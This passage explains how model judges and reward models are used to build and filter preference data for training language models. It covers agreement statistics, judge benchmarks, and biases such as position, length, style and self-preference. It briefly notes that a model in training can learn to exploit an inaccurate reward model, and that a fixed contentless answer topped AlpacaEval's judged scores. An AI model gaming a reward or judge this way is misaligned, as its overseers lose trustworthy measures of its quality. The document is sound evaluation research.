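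In one medical pair, the criterion requires the answer to name omega-3 fatty acids as the drug that carries no added risk of muscle damage. The chosen response does so and scores 9 on the criterion and 8 blind. The rejected response recommends fenofibrate, which carries that risk, and scores 1 on the criterion and 6 blind. The criterion gap is 8 and the blind gap is 2, so the ratio is 1 and the pair's rank score is 2. The blind judge gave a fluent wrong answer a fairly high score, but scoring against the criterion exposed the mistake. CAPS would drop a pair with a criterion gap of 2 and a blind gap of 5, a ratio of 0.4, because something other than the criterion must explain most of the difference.

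Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 20,000 general-purpose CAPS pairs and, for comparison, on 35,000 human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3. IFBench is similar to IFEval but harder. Both columns show strict scores.

| Model and data | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no DPO | 82.3 | 25.7 | 57.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, human-labelled pairs | 84.5 | 32.3 | 66.5 | 59.0 |
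| Qwen3-8B, CAPS | 86.3 | 35.0 | 68.6 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, no DPO | 85.4 | 27.7 | 63.2 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, human-labelled pairs | 85.0 | 34.7 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, CAPS | 87.4 | 38.3 | 72.5 | 79.7 |

CAPS did better on every test, by 1 to 4 points on the first three and by much more on creative writing. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Wang and colleagues extracted the general criteria from the HelpSteer3 pairs, so CAPS reused the human annotators' preferences. CAPS also had new responses from recent models, so the comparison is not simply between synthetic and human data.

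A more controlled test starts from 5,000 of the HelpSteer3 criteria. On IFBench, 3,000 CAPS pairs matched 5,000 of the original human-labelled pairs, and 6,500 CAPS pairs did slightly better than 10,000 human-labelled ones. Increasing the number of CAPS pairs to 13,000 added little. CAPS therefore seems to have a real but moderate advantage.

The method also discards most of the responses it generates. For the medical version, the team scored nearly 900,000 responses in 5.4 million judge calls and kept about 2,000 pairs. They estimate the cost at $1,600 to $1,900, or 80 to 95 cents per pair. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.3 on HealthBench when trained on these pairs, about the same as the 45.2 it scored when trained on the 35,000 human-labelled pairs.

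To see how much the selection contributes, the researchers also drew pairs at random from the same pool of responses, with no judge deciding which was better. On IFBench, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 25.7 to 29.7, compared with 35.0 for full CAPS. On PLawBench, a test of Chinese legal practice, it fell from 41.3 to 33.4, while full CAPS raised it to 47.9. Wang and colleagues explain that two legal answers can be equally fluent but apply different statutes, so a random label often favours the answer that applies the wrong one. With a few thousand pairs, each covering its own point of law, there may be no correct pair to offset a particular mistake, which could explain why the score fell instead of staying the same.

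## How closely model judges agree with people

Much of the trust in model judges comes from an early test of GPT-4. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had six models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and asked 58 people, mostly graduate students, to pick the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people.

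Both figures leave out ties, which removes about a third of the votes. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties, so the 85% excludes many of the pairs that were hard for it to judge. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them.

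It may seem odd that GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, but occasional human slips could explain it. Suppose that each pair has an answer most people would prefer, and that each person picks it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two people agree when both pick it or both miss it:

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.81 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \approx 0.89$$

A perfect judge would then agree with a randomly chosen person only 89% of the time, so 85% is close to the highest rate possible on these questions.

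### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither judge reads the answers, as long as both nearly always give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance if each judge assigned verdicts at random in its usual proportions.

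Correcting agreement for chance can reverse a comparison, as in the fixed-budget study by Banerjee and colleagues. Two people and gpt-oss-20b, the judge used for the study's win rates, compared trained models' responses with reference responses. A second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, repeated gpt-oss-20b's comparisons on a larger set. The table gives raw agreement, with kappa in brackets.

| Pair of judges | Comparisons per task | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
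|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 50 | 80% (0.58) | 60% (0.21) |
| First person and gpt-oss-20b | 50 | 72% (0.43) | 78% (0.56) |
| Second person and gpt-oss-20b | 50 | 76% (0.50) | 66% (0.30) |
| gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.8-27B | 2,048 for each of five models | 84% (0.44) | 66% (0.30) |

On helpfulness, the two model judges have higher raw agreement than the two people but a lower kappa. Solving the formula for chance agreement explains why:

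$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}: \qquad \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52, \qquad \frac{0.84 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} \approx 0.71$$

The people's agreement was 28 points above chance out of a possible 48, and the models' was 13 points above chance out of a possible 29. Two judges would agree 71% of the time by chance if each picked the same side, presumably the trained model's, about 82% of the time. The 71% is approximate because the table gives averages over five models and kappa is not a linear function of agreement.

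The human comparison is based on very little data. On helpfulness, the gap between 80% and 72% is four comparisons out of 50. The 95% confidence interval for the 80% runs from about 67% to 89%, and the interval for the two people's 60% agreement on summaries runs from 46% to 72%, which includes chance. Both annotators co-wrote the paper and followed the same instructions as the judge, so they may have agreed more than outsiders would. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with each person roughly as often as the people agree with each other. The figures are consistent with this, but the sample is too small to rule out a sizeable gap. About 400 comparisons would narrow the margin of error to 4 points.

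Kappa can change sharply over a single example when one verdict is rare, as faults are in a fairly clean dataset. Suppose two graders each flag 2 examples out of 100. If they flag different ones, they agree on 96% of examples, but kappa is −0.02. If they share one flagged example, agreement rises to 98% and kappa to 0.49. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human labels on one kind of violation and about zero on two others, partly because violations were so rare. A builder checking a filter for rare faults should therefore have people label extra flagged examples, and report both kappa and how many faults the judge catches.

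### Agreement on order

For numerical grades, researchers often report a correlation instead. Suppose that people grade four examples 5, 4, 4 and 2, and a judge grades them 4, 3, 3 and 1. The rank correlation is 1, although the judge never gives an example the same grade as the people do. Selecting the top three examples would produce the same subset from either set of grades. Selecting every example graded 4 or higher would keep three examples based on the people's grades, but only one based on the judge's.

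In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), Han, Titericz and colleagues tested 54 models as graders and found that the grades from 36 of them had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human grade. Only 27 of those 36 also agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other, as measured by kappa.

A judge can also rank whole models correctly while making many mistakes on individual responses. Suppose that model A's answer is better on 60% of prompts and that the judge picks the better answer 75% of the time. Its win rate for A will be

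$$0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.55$$

With 2,048 prompts, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so the judge will almost certainly rank A first. But the same judge would mislabel a quarter of the preference pairs in a dataset. A judge's ability to reproduce a human leaderboard is therefore weak support for using it to label data.

### Repeatability and validity

Banerjee and colleagues checked the consistency of Qwen-3-32B, the judge that labelled their preference pairs, by measuring how often its 32 votes on a pair matched the majority vote. The rate was 91.9% for helpfulness and 88.1% for summarisation, compared with about 57% expected from coin flips.

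These numbers show that another round of voting would produce mostly the same labels, but not that people would agree with them. A judge that always picked the longer response would score 100% on this measure. The two human annotators assessed gpt-oss-20b's verdicts, not Qwen-3-32B's labels, so the study has no direct human check on its training labels. Labelling was probably also the harder task, because both candidates came from the same 8-billion-parameter model and may have been more alike than a trained model's response and a reference.

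In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes measured repeatability and accuracy for the same judges. On one benchmark, JudgeBench, which pairs a correct response with an incorrect one, Qwen 3 8B had a repeatability of 0.98, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its kappa with the correct labels was only 0.29. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 37% of its verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 was less repeatable, at 0.88, but had a kappa of 0.72. Shuffling the order between votes, as Banerjee and colleagues did, exposes a preference for one position but not for length or style, because those stay with the response when it moves.

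### Judges of 2025 and 2026

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including the leading models of the time. Here are some of the results, with kappa in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (0.51) | 96.4% (0.84) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (0.49) | 95.6% (0.88) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (0.47) | 66.4% (0.28) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% (0.46) | 81.2% (0.61) |
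| gpt-oss-120b | 83.3% (0.44) | 85.4% (0.69) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% (0.45) | 66.7% (0.31) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% (0.41) | 64.5% (0.29) |

On MT-Bench, the best judges of 2026 agree with people no more often than GPT-4 did in 2023. Given the 89% ceiling, disagreement among people probably limits the score more than the judges do. JudgeBench separates the same models clearly. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench by kappa, so a judge can match people's preferences on ordinary chat and still be poor at spotting wrong answers. The JudgeBench column is more useful for data that teaches mathematics or code.

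Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.51 on MT-Bench to chance agreement. But with three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out and the kappas seem to include. With ties, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023. The team also switched off or limited the models' reasoning before each verdict, so the scores may understate what these judges can do.

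### Where agreement is high and where it is low

Agreement depends on how different the two responses are. When Zheng and colleagues sorted their comparisons by the gap in win rate between the two models, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A builder who samples one model twice and has a model judge pick the better response will get agreement near the bottom of that range, since pairs from a strong and a weak model are much easier to label correctly.

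A reference answer also makes grading easier. Han and colleagues gave their 54 models a question, a response and a correct answer, and asked whether the response was right, partly right or wrong. Three trained annotators graded 1,994 responses the same way, with an average kappa of 0.80 between them. Among the leading models, Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had the highest kappa with people, 0.81. The same model had the lowest kappa on JudgeBench, 0.27, in Norman and colleagues' test. The questions differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the reference answer, which lets the judge compare two texts instead of solving the problem. A builder can use a cheap open judge if they already have trusted answers, but otherwise needs one that can solve the problem.

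Agreement is also high on narrow questions of fact. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted answers by how fully they recalled known facts, and its labels matched people's 90–93% of the time (kappa 0.82–0.88). Clear rules help too. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people who checked whether responses broke a specific rule agreed with the judge 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71). Within three pairs of these people, agreement was 88.9% (kappa 0.76).

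The wording of a criterion can affect agreement more than the choice of judge. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) took a majority vote of three models on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The vote's kappa with the human consensus was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to refer the user to help, but only 0.34 on whether the reply embellished the user's beliefs. The overall kappa was 0.74, no better than the best single model's 0.75, so adding judges did not make up for the vague criteria.

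People disagree with each other on matters of opinion. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) had two people and GPT-4.1 rate on a five-point scale how strongly responses endorsed a restriction. The two people gave the same rating 56% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched one of them 80% of the time and the other 62%. Nearly all the disagreements were by one point. Someone who filtered data with a strict threshold on such ratings would get a different dataset depending on which person's ratings the judge matched more closely.

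Results on specialist material are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, reports a median kappa of 0.78 between model judges and human experts across ten studies. In one study it covers, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with people when checking medical concepts, but 0.24 when the concepts had been altered. In *NormasTCU* (2026), people and models rated search results in a Brazilian Portuguese collection. Kappa ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 between people and from 0.63 to 0.91 between models, but was mostly between 0.41 and 0.60 between a person and a model. The models agreed with each other more than with people, so a second model's approval is weak evidence that people would approve.

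An older or smaller model can be the better judge. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.2-pro did on whether a model had stated a particular consideration.

### How judge and reward-model benchmarks work

A benchmark for judges needs pairs or groups of responses with a known winner. In MT-Bench, human votes decide the winner. JudgeBench and most of RewardBench 2 use correctness instead, so disagreement between people doesn't limit the score a judge can reach, but these benchmarks no longer measure which responses people prefer.

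In *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues replaced the original RewardBench, on which 15 of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges now score above 90%. The new benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Most come with one good response and three bad ones, so a random guess is right 25% of the time. The team found the good response in a different way for each subject:

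- For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which responses were accurate.
- For precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u", a program checked whether each response complied.
- For mathematics, the team compared each answer with the majority answer, then verified every example by hand.
- For safety, GPT-4o applied a rubric and people checked the results.
- For relevance, a model answered a slightly altered prompt to produce the off-topic responses.

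Questions in a sixth group have several correct answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. This group tests whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring one of the correct answers. The factual group depends most on model judgment, because a judge that shares the two models' mistakes gets credit for them.

In 2025 a Skywork reward model with only 8 billion parameters had the highest average score, 84.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5 when prompted as judges. All three did worst on precise instructions, scoring 66, 62 and 42 respectively.

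How a builder uses a judge can matter as much as which model it is. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), Lail and Markham, who work at the evaluation company Composo, tested GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2 without the sixth group. When it scored each response once, from 1 to 10, it was right on 71.7% of examples. Averaging eight scores per response raised this to 81.5%, and adding a one-sentence criterion for each subject raised it to 83.6%. One of the smaller models they tested got the best result, 85.8%, using both techniques.

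Much of the gain from averaging seems to come from breaking ties, which Lail and Markham counted as errors. Ties fell from 20.4% of examples to 4.5%. Averaging just three scores gave most of the benefit, so it can break ties at a filtering threshold with little extra compute.

Newer benchmarks cover other settings. *RankJudge* (2026) generates synthetic tests with several turns, and *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests judges in several languages.

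### Benchmark accuracy and training results

A judge that scores higher on a benchmark should produce better labels and so a better model. The best evidence for this comes from choosing among finished responses. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests with the SFT version of Tülu 3, then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy or quality of the answers picked. The experiment involved no training, but it closely resembles picking the preferred response for a preference pair.

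The link between reward models' benchmark scores and downstream results is much weaker in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tülu 3 model, which started with an average score of 54.1, with each of 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced models of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO had reached. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different line of models than the one being trained. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, also found a weak link. Its rankings had a rank correlation of 0.37 with results after reinforcement learning, compared with at most 0.14 for two other benchmarks.

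In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues offer one explanation. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between them. Suppose that a model converts 68 °F correctly half the time and stops at 36 the other half. One reward model scores the two answers 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 0.8 and 0.2. Both are perfectly accurate, but the variance of the scores is 0.000025 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

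$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If every prompt looked like this one, the minimum time would be about 15 times as long with the first reward model.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a separate reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. One reward model they trained with ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were squeezed into a narrow range. It improved the model more slowly than less accurate reward models did, including some that ranked only about two-thirds of the model's own responses correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy.

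Accuracy still matters. The squeezed reward model was artificial, and the less accurate ones showed their advantage in short runs. With longer training, the model being trained can learn to exploit an inaccurate reward model's mistakes, and the true reward may fall. In another experiment, the least accurate of four public reward models spread its scores the most and produced the largest gain in its own score, but not the largest gain in the true reward.

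Low variance is also less of a problem when building a dataset. If the judge only decides which response is the chosen one, it only needs to rank the responses correctly, because DPO doesn't use the scores. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for picking the best of several responses. The score gap does matter if the builder filters pairs by margin.

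For labelling, the bigger concern is which responses the benchmark contains. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on UltraFeedback's responses and another only on responses from the language model they were about to train. The first was more accurate on UltraFeedback (76% to 63%), but the second was more accurate on the language model's responses (66% to 59%). A builder who chose between them by accuracy on UltraFeedback would have picked the worse one for labelling new pairs from that language model. The builder could have found this out by having people label a few hundred of those pairs first.

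## Systematic errors of model judges

Consistent errors harm training more than random ones, but a judge's accuracy does not show which kind it makes. Two judges may both be right 80% of the time, one with scattered mistakes and the other with a bias towards long answers. A builder therefore has to test for each bias separately, usually by changing one feature of the answers and keeping the rest the same.

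### Position

To test a judge for position bias, a builder shows it the same two answers in both orders. A biased judge tends to pick the same slot both times, whichever answer is in it. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports this test for four judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries, with no ties allowed. gpt-oss-120b picked the same slot both times least often, on 24% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%.

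If a builder shows each pair only once, in random order, the label is random for any pair where the judge's choice depends on position. Assuming that one summary in each pair is better, position alone would mislabel about 12% of pairs with gpt-oss-120b and 26% with DeepSeek-V3.1. A fixed order is worse because, if the larger model's answer always comes first, all of these errors favour the same model.

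Norman and colleagues instead measure how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half. On MT-Bench, the gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083. This number can hide a lot of reversals. If a judge picks the first slot both times on a share *f*₁ of pairs and the second slot both times on a share *f*₂, then, leaving out ties,

$$\left|P(\text{first slot wins}) - 0.5\right| = \frac{|f_1 - f_2|}{2}$$

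Position bias can be scored as the share of pairs on which a judge picks the first answer in both orders, minus the share on which it picks the second in both orders. A judge with both shares at 0.2 scores zero even though it contradicts itself on 40% of pairs. Something similar seems to have happened in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). GPT-4.1-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, close to even, but 24 of the questions showed a significant position effect when tested individually.

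The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model gave order-dependent verdicts on 329 pairs and picked the second slot both times on 273 of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot both times on 794 of its 908 order-dependent pairs and the first slot on only one, although its bias on MT-Bench was only 0.041. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference for either slot. A judge's published bias is therefore a poor guide to its bias on a new dataset, so a builder needs to repeat the test with their own prompt and data.

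The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality, as they often are when both come from the same model. Grading one answer at a time does not fully avoid the problem, because the prompt still lists the possible scores in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tests for this by rotating the list so that each score appears equally often in each position.

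### Order swapping and voting

The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues used with GPT-4 and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends, is to judge every pair in both orders and record contradictory verdicts as ties. This doubles the number of judge calls and leaves mostly the easy pairs with a label. With a judge like DeepSeek-V3.1, fewer than half of the summary pairs would have one.

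A statistical model can make use of inconsistent verdicts too. A standard approach adds an order term β to the formula that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first wins})}{P(\text{second wins})} = q_{\text{first}} - q_{\text{second}} + \beta$$

Suppose answer A is better than B by 0.5 and β is 1. The judge picks A 82% of the time when A comes first and 38% when it comes second. The log-odds for A are 1.5 and −0.5, and their average, 0.5, is the true difference. *DIAL* (2026) estimates the effect of order separately for several judges, then uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the corrected scores with people's preferences. Using a single β per judge assumes that order has the same effect on every pair, but the mixed results for GPT-4.1-mini make this doubtful.

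Majority voting removes a different kind of error. Suppose that on 80% of pairs each vote is right with probability 0.8, and that on the other 20% the worse answer is longer and each vote is right with probability only 0.3. With independent votes, the results are:

| Pairs | One vote right | Majority of nine right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (80%) | 80% | 98% |
| Worse answer is longer (20%) | 30% | 10% |
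| All | 70% | 80% |

Voting improves the total but makes the judge more consistently wrong on the pairs where it is biased. More votes would not raise the total above 80%. Voting can cancel position bias if half the votes use each answer order, but not if the order is fixed, which is why GPT-4o-mini's majority verdicts still favoured the first answer.

A panel of different models helps only as far as their errors differ. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, averaging *n* judges reduces the error variance as much as averaging this many independent ones:

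$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the judges' errors have a pairwise correlation (ρ) of 0.5, a panel of three is equivalent to 1.5 independent judges, and no panel is equivalent to more than two. A panel can reduce the effect of one model's bias towards its own answers, but not of a bias that all its members share, such as a preference for long answers.

### Length

People often prefer longer answers as well. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reproduces AlpacaEval figures in which always picking the longer answer matched the human majority 62% of the time, compared with 66% for a single person. A judge can therefore score quite well on agreement with human labels while relying heavily on length.

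*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how answer length affects a model judge's scores by asking the same model for shorter or longer answers. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer to 805 instructions with one it wrote itself, so its own win rate is 50% by construction. That rate fell to 22.9% when the researchers told GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

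Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on a model *m* against the baseline *b*:

$$P(m \text{ wins on } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{\text{sd}(\Delta\text{len})}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

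The first term measures the model's overall quality. The second depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, measured in standard deviations. The tanh function flattens this effect, so a gap of three standard deviations counts barely more than a gap of two. The third term accounts for differences in instruction difficulty. After fitting, the length term is set to zero and the predicted probabilities are averaged over all the instructions.

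Suppose a model's quality term is −0.4, its length coefficient φ is 1, and its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the instruction term, its log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, a win rate of 59%. Removing the length term lowers the log-odds to −0.4, a win rate of 40%, so the model was ahead only because its answers were longer.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older GPT-4 version, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but with only 38 models compared, that improvement could be chance (p = 0.07).

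A model could raise its corrected score by giving very short answers to the questions it does badly on, because the regression would then attribute its losses to length. Dubois and colleagues add a small penalty on φ to limit this. A deeper problem is that some long answers win because they contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into a part that does not depend on length, such as correctness, and a part that reflects how much information the answer holds. Setting the length term to zero removes credit for useful information as well as for padding.

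The correction also applies to a model's overall win rate, so it does not identify which preference labels in a dataset are wrong. A dataset builder can compare the lengths of kept and discarded examples, or rank examples only against others of similar length. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, which takes little effort, or cutting all answers to a fixed length, which could remove a good answer's conclusion.

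Length bias may be weaker in current judges. Under one prompt, Norman and colleagues found a correlation of at most about 0.01 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges. They warn against assuming that this holds for other prompts. If better answers tend to be longer, even an unbiased judge should show some positive correlation, so values this close to zero may partly reflect how the team computed them.

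### Style, formatting and the constant answer

Tatsu-lab's documentation for *AlpacaEval* warns that automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy. Human voters respond to presentation too. When LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, controlled for length and markdown (headings, bold text and lists) in 2024, the ranking of models changed.

A researcher can isolate the effect of style by rewriting the answers without changing their content and having the judge compare them again. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this in *Preference Leakage* while studying why judges favour models trained on the judges' own answers. They used Qwen-3-8B to remove one kind of feature at a time. For the GPT and Gemini judges, neutralising style, such as tone and sentence rhythm, reduced the bias score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising format reduced it to 9.8%, and changing individual words reduced it to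 11.2%. For the Llama and Gemini judges, the reductions were smaller, from 18.8% to between 14.5% and 18.2%. Rewriting is an imperfect remedy because it gives every answer some of the rewriter's style and can introduce mistakes.

In the most extreme failure, a fixed text with no useful content, which ignored the question, got top scores on several benchmarks with model judges. According to Klu, it has the highest length-controlled win rate in AlpacaEval's official data, 86.5%, so the length correction did not stop it. The best ordinary submissions also score suspiciously well. A fine-tuned version of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 has a length-controlled win rate of 77% against GPT-4 Turbo, which probably reflects how well its training suited the judge more than its abilities.

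The leaderboard's data now marks the constant answer as adversarial. The maintainers last updated the leaderboard in December 2024 and added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but scores from different judges are not comparable. Neither the label nor the new option guarantees that a judge will give such an answer a low score. A builder can include a few empty or irrelevant answers in every judging run and investigate if any score well.

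### Self-preference and merit

A judge that prefers its own answers may simply be right. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) makes this objection to plain win rates, which cannot distinguish a biased judge from a strong one. Suppose a judge's own answer is truly better on 70% of questions. It gives its own answer an average probability of 0.9 on those questions and 0.4 on the rest. Its self-preference is

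$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$$

That is a net 5 points more than its answers deserve, because the judge gives them 12 points they did not earn and withholds 7 that they did.

Several study designs try to separate a judge's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts independent "gold" scores from the scores a judge gives its own answers. This difference can overstate self-preference if the judge scores all answers too high. For example, if a judge gives its own answers 8.5 where the gold score is 7.5, but also scores other models' answers 0.8 too high, only 0.2 of the 1-point difference is self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) therefore uses a regression that allows for differences in how high judges score overall.

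Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for question difficulty. On questions where the judge's own answer is wrong or inferior, they measure how much probability the judge gives that answer against a better one. They then replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that also loses to the better one. Any extra probability for the judge's own answer is self-preference, because the question is equally hard for the judge both times. The third column of the table is calculated from the other two figures.

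| Judge and task | Own inferior answer | Another model's inferior answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

On average, the control accounts for about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured, but the results vary widely between judges. GPT-4 judged its own inferior summaries more harshly than other models', while more than a third of Llama-3.3-70B's apparent bias on MMLU remained after the control. The largest remaining biases are often in the stronger open models, which a builder would choose as judges. Most of the models date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the results for large models rest on only 20 to 60 questions. For open-ended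 tasks, the labels come from the majority vote of three other models, which may share biases.

Newer evidence also suggests that authorship matters less when the judge cannot see it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which models make selections instead of writing text, so style could not serve as a clue. Without labels, self-preference disappeared and a small effect in the other direction remained. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. A builder should therefore remove model names from the data before grading, including sentences in which an assistant names its developer, although the style of the text will remain as a clue.

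A judge may favour its own style without recognising it. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B had a median perplexity of 1.3 on its own answers, 2.6 on those of other models of similar size and 7.0 on human ones. The paper cites earlier work that links self-preference to low perplexity. If judges do favour text that is predictable to them, they will also favour other models that write like them.

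### Facts and reasoning beyond the judge

Roytburg and colleagues' control also shows how judges perform on questions they cannot answer. On the MMLU questions that Llama-3.3-70B had got wrong, it compared another model's wrong answer with a correct one and gave the wrong answer an average probability of 42%. That is not much better than a coin flip, and it cannot be explained by the judge favouring its own answers.

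A judge that cannot tell which answer is right may fall back on irrelevant features, such as the order of the answers. When Norman and colleagues moved from MT-Bench to the harder correctness questions of JudgeBench, the share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped rose from 8% to 25% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 13% to 38% for GPT-4o-mini. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judges on JudgeBench, the share fell by about 40%. Position bias on hard questions is thus partly due to a lack of ability, which order swapping does not fix, since it only turns many of the wrong labels into ties.

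The strongest judges have largely overcome this weakness on current benchmarks, but it remains a problem for the small open judges that builders can afford to run on millions of examples. Trusted reference answers help here too, and for code, so does a program that runs the tests. Roytburg and colleagues found that asking judges to reason step by step reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models. Open-ended factual claims often have no answer key, so the builder needs a judge with access to sources or a person who knows the subject.

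### When related models write, filter and grade

These biases can add up when related models write the data, filter it and grade the model trained on it. Suppose half of a generator's answers use bullet lists, which make them neither better nor worse. A related filter keeps 60% of the answers with lists and 30% of the others, so lists appear in two thirds of the training data, and the trained model uses them two thirds of the time. A related judge then picks a list over plain prose 70% of the time and is otherwise indifferent. Against a reference model that uses lists half the time, the trained model's win rate is

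$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.7 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 = 0.533$$

Without the filter it would have been 50%. The builder sees a gain of 3.3 points and concludes that the filter found better data, but it only selected more lists. Pipelines like this are common. TACOS, for example, uses GPT-4 as both filter and final judge.

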